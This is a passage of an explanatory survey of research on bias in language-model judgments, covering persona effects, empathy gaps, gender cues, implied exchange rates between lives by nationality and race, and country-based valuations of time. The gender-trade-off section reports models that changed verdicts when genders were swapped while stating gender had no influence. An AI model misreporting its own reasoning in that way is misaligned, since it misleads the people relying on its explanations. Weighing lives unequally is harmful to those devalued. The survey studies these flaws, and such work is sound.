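A prompt can also give the model an identity to judge from. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B, all from 2024 or 2025, 500 invented identities that combined age, gender, country, class, politics and personality. The models then judged 131 posts about quarrels that had divided human readers evenly. Scores ran from 1, which blames the poster, to 5, which blames the others involved, and people averaged 3. GPT-4o averaged 2.86 without an identity, and its average stayed below 3 for every group of identities.

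Verdicts varied most with the judge's politics and personality. Authoritarian-right judges blamed the author most and libertarian-left judges least. This is hardly a failure of label invariance, because the prompt told the model to adopt a political outlook, which is a set of values. The smaller effects of age, gender and country are harder to defend, because being 60 or French doesn't specify a view about quarrels, so the model had to supply one from what it associates with such people.

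These judges were all outsiders to the quarrel. Asking a model to answer as each party in turn would be a different test, because each party has something to lose. The results with outsiders give a town that wants an impartial verdict a reason not to assign its judge a persona.

### Predicting how strongly someone feels

Before reaching a verdict, a judge has to estimate how much an event matters to the person it happens to. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) tested whether this estimate depends on who makes it. The study used four open models from 2024: the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B.

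Hou and colleagues gave the model a persona, such as a white person, and described something that had happened to someone else, such as a string of job rejections. The model predicted how strongly the other person had felt a given emotion, from 0 to 100. The study used 6,050 events that people had reported from their own lives, and varied the race or ethnicity, nationality and religion of both the persona and the person described.

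Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap, with predictions averaging about 27 points higher when the persona and the person described shared a race or ethnicity. One prompt with a strong instruction to stay in character raised the gap to about 52 points, while naming the emotion in the story lowered it to about 16. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B had almost no gap on average. Mistral and Qwen fell between them, but Hou and colleagues measured each gap relative to the spread of that model's own predictions, which can make a small difference in points look large.

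The label clearly should not have affected the answer, because how sad someone was about a job rejection cannot depend on the race of a stranger who reads about it later. This is a problem even if the model was accurately imitating people, who also tend to feel less for members of other groups. The town needs to know what Ana feels, and an accurate imitation of a prejudiced neighbour would give it the wrong number.

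### Gender in the verdict

Labels can also affect the verdict directly. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) started from 550 claims, half fair and half unfair. One claim, for example, was that someone deserves a raise for working hard. They wrote each claim in 27 versions that differed only in pronouns, names and gender labels, and had nine models classify every version as fair or unfair. The most accurate model was Grok 4 Fast, from 2025, and most of the others were older or smaller.

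The models were generally most likely to call a claim fair if it was in the third person and least likely if it addressed somebody as "you". They also tended to favour non-binary people over women, and women over men. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, called claims about non-binary people fair about 10 percentage points more often than claims about men. This leniency made it less accurate, because half of the claims were unfair.

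Fernandes and colleagues suspect that models have learned to associate non-binary people with equality and inclusion because training text often discusses them together. The wording of the labels probably contributes too. Many took the form "as a man" or "as a woman", and someone who says he deserves a raise "as a man" can seem to be giving his sex as part of the reason. A model that marked him down for that would be responding to the sentence's meaning.

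*Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (Liu, Yu and Liu, 2026) mostly avoids this difficulty. In each case, two people propose different decisions, each favouring a different value, such as security or independence. The researchers changed only the genders of the two people. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-Max, a larger model from 2025.

When a man and a woman exchanged genders, the models changed their decisions in 8.1 percent of cases on average. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since repeated runs of one model gave almost identical answers. A model that switched proposals after the exchange had chosen the same gender both times. In these cases, every model usually chose the woman, at rates ranging from 69 to 99 percent. Across all cases with a man and a woman, the models chose the woman's proposal only 52 to 55 percent of the time.

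Liu and colleagues also asked the models whether gender had influenced each decision. Whenever GPT-4o mini or Qwen3-Max changed its decision after the genders were swapped, it reported no influence for at least one of the two answers. The written reasons usually cited the merits of the proposal. So the town has to swap the labels and ask again to find this kind of bias, because it cannot detect it from the judge's explanation of a single verdict.

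### Exchange rates between lives

A model's choices also imply how much weight it gives to different people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) worked out these weights from thousands of simple choices. In each prompt, they described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. Some outcomes involved saving different numbers of people from different countries.

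The researchers treated the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They found the means and variances that best fitted the model's choices. Then they fitted a curve for each country X, giving the utility of saving N of its people:

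U(N) = a ln N + b.

The exchange rate between two countries is the number of lives in one that has the same utility as a single life in the other. If both curves have the same slope a, and Japan's b is higher than America's by some gap, one Japanese life is worth

N = e^(gap/a)

With a slope of 1 and a gap of 2.3, N is about 10 American lives, roughly the rate that Mazeika and colleagues found for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The same results put a Nigerian life at around 20 American ones. The years of life that a rescue would save can't explain this, since life expectancy is much lower in Nigeria than in the United States.

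The formula can make a model look far more prejudiced than it is when the slope is small, meaning that the model barely reacts to how many people it saves. Suppose the gap is only 0.23. With a slope of 1, one Japanese life is worth 1.26 American lives. With a slope of 0.1, the same gap gives a rate of 10 to 1.

Another objection is that the forced choice doesn't let a model answer that all lives are equal, or choose to draw lots, as Diamond might have wanted. Mazeika and colleagues partly dealt with this by presenting each pair in both orders. An indifferent model that always answers "A" then picks each outcome half the time, and the fit treats the two as equal. Presenting both orders doesn't help if the model breaks ties by some faint association with a country's name, which might never affect its answers if it could decline to choose.

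The question is also ambiguous, because the prompt doesn't say that the people in the rejected outcome will die. The model may therefore be comparing two pieces of good news. In an informal rerun with GPT-4o, stating who would die under each option reduced the rate from about 6 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. The study's lead author has since said that rates also come much closer to 1 when models reason before answering.

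Newer models give mixed results. "LLM Exchange Rates, Updated", by the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium, used a similar method to compare racial groups. Grok 4 Fast treated them about equally, but the choices of Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, implied that saving a Black person was worth about eight times as much as saving a white person. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* covers several models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but its questions about countries are about whose influence the model would welcome and which country it trusts, so it can't show whether these models still weigh lives unequally.

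Even a well-measured exchange rate may hold only for one kind of task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task at all. The models, which included Llama 3.3 70B (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), could reason briefly before choosing. The broad order of the outcomes stayed much the same, but the exchange rates between them changed by a median factor of 2.47.

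A shift of that size could change which project gets the grant. Adding up gains favours the ramp once Ana's gains count more than 1.5 times as much as Ben's. A model that weighted their gains equally in a news article, but Ana's 2.47 times as heavily in a school essay, would choose the concerts in the article and the ramp in the essay.

More capable models were not more consistent across tasks. In a separate experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had the same five models compare 15 countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. Across 60 combinations of a question and a pair of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices differed significantly between the two tasks in 33, compared with 15 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. A test of one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model will treat people in actual use.

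### The price of an hour

Lives should trade at one to one, but many other things reasonably have different prices in different places. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five models from late 2025 and 2026 whether a user should accept a payment in return for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. The offers ran from $1 to $25, and only the user's country changed. For each of 193 countries the researchers estimated the amount at which the model switched from refusing to accepting. The averages for two continents were:

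| Model | Africa | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.1 | $20.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.3 | $6.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.1 | $6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.6 | $8.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.5 | $18.5 |

All five models set the highest price for Europeans, and four of them set the lowest for Africans. For DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, differences in average income account for more than 80 percent of the variation between countries. Income explains much less of the variation for the other models, whose answers also depended more on the prompt's wording. With one version of the prompt, Mistral Large 3 put every country at $25.

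He et al. take no position on whether it is unfair to accept less money on behalf of a Kenyan than on behalf of a Belgian. They point out that wages and the cost of a delay vary, but that people may resent having their time valued differently.

Extended sympathy suggests a way to separate the two concerns. Suppose an hour's wait lowers each user's well-being by 6 units. If an extra dollar is worth 1 unit to the Belgian and 3 to the Kenyan, $6 compensates the Belgian and $2 compensates the Kenyan. The amounts differ because a dollar does more for the Kenyan, and a judge who cared equally about both users would arrive at these amounts too.

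But if a clinic has to delay one of the two appointments and uses these prices to choose, it will always delay the Kenyan, because that costs only $2, even though the wait is just as bad for both. The lower price is fair compensation, but it doesn't mean the Kenyan's time matters less. An assistant that knows only the user's country may get even the compensation wrong, because a surgeon in Nairobi can lose more from an hour's delay than a pensioner in Brussels. Models estimate people's views less accurately for some countries than for others, so these mistakes may affect users in some countries more than others.

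### When a judge should ignore the person

In some decisions, facts that matter a great deal to a person should have no influence. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges and a group of law students. The defendant had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically towards the crimes.

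The experiment varied the defendant and an earlier ruling. One defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while the other mocked the court and showed no remorse. They also had different nationalities. The earlier ruling supported either upholding the conviction or overturning it. GPT-4o judged each of the four combinations 25 times.

GPT-4o followed the earlier ruling to a significant extent, but the defendant's character made no significant difference to its decisions. When the earlier ruling supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the remorseful man's conviction all 25 times, while only 40 percent of the federal judges who considered that combination did so. Sympathy influenced the judges, though none mentioned it in their reasons. The students behaved much more like GPT-4o than the judges did.

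Posner and Saran then told the model that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should take this into account. The defendant's character still had no significant effect. GPT-4o often acknowledged his efforts at reconciliation but dismissed them, writing in one case that they "do not mitigate the severity of his actions during the war". But the new instruction also removed the effect of the earlier ruling. The model upheld convictions even more often than before, so any other fact had little chance of changing its decision. This result is therefore weaker evidence than the first that sympathy consistently fails to affect the model's decisions.

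Indifference to what the defendant did after the war seems like a virtue on this appeal, because his later conduct doesn't affect what the law on aiding a crime requires. Posner and Saran note, however, that a judge might treat remorse as evidence of the defendant's state of mind when he acted. Remorse could also be relevant at sentencing, and a judge who ignored it there would be neglecting part of the case.

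The grant is different again, because the town has to judge the residents' circumstances. Ana's charm and Ben's bad manners should make no difference. But if the town told a model to consider how hard it is for Ana to get into the library, a verdict that treated her difficulty as regrettable but irrelevant would fail at the task.
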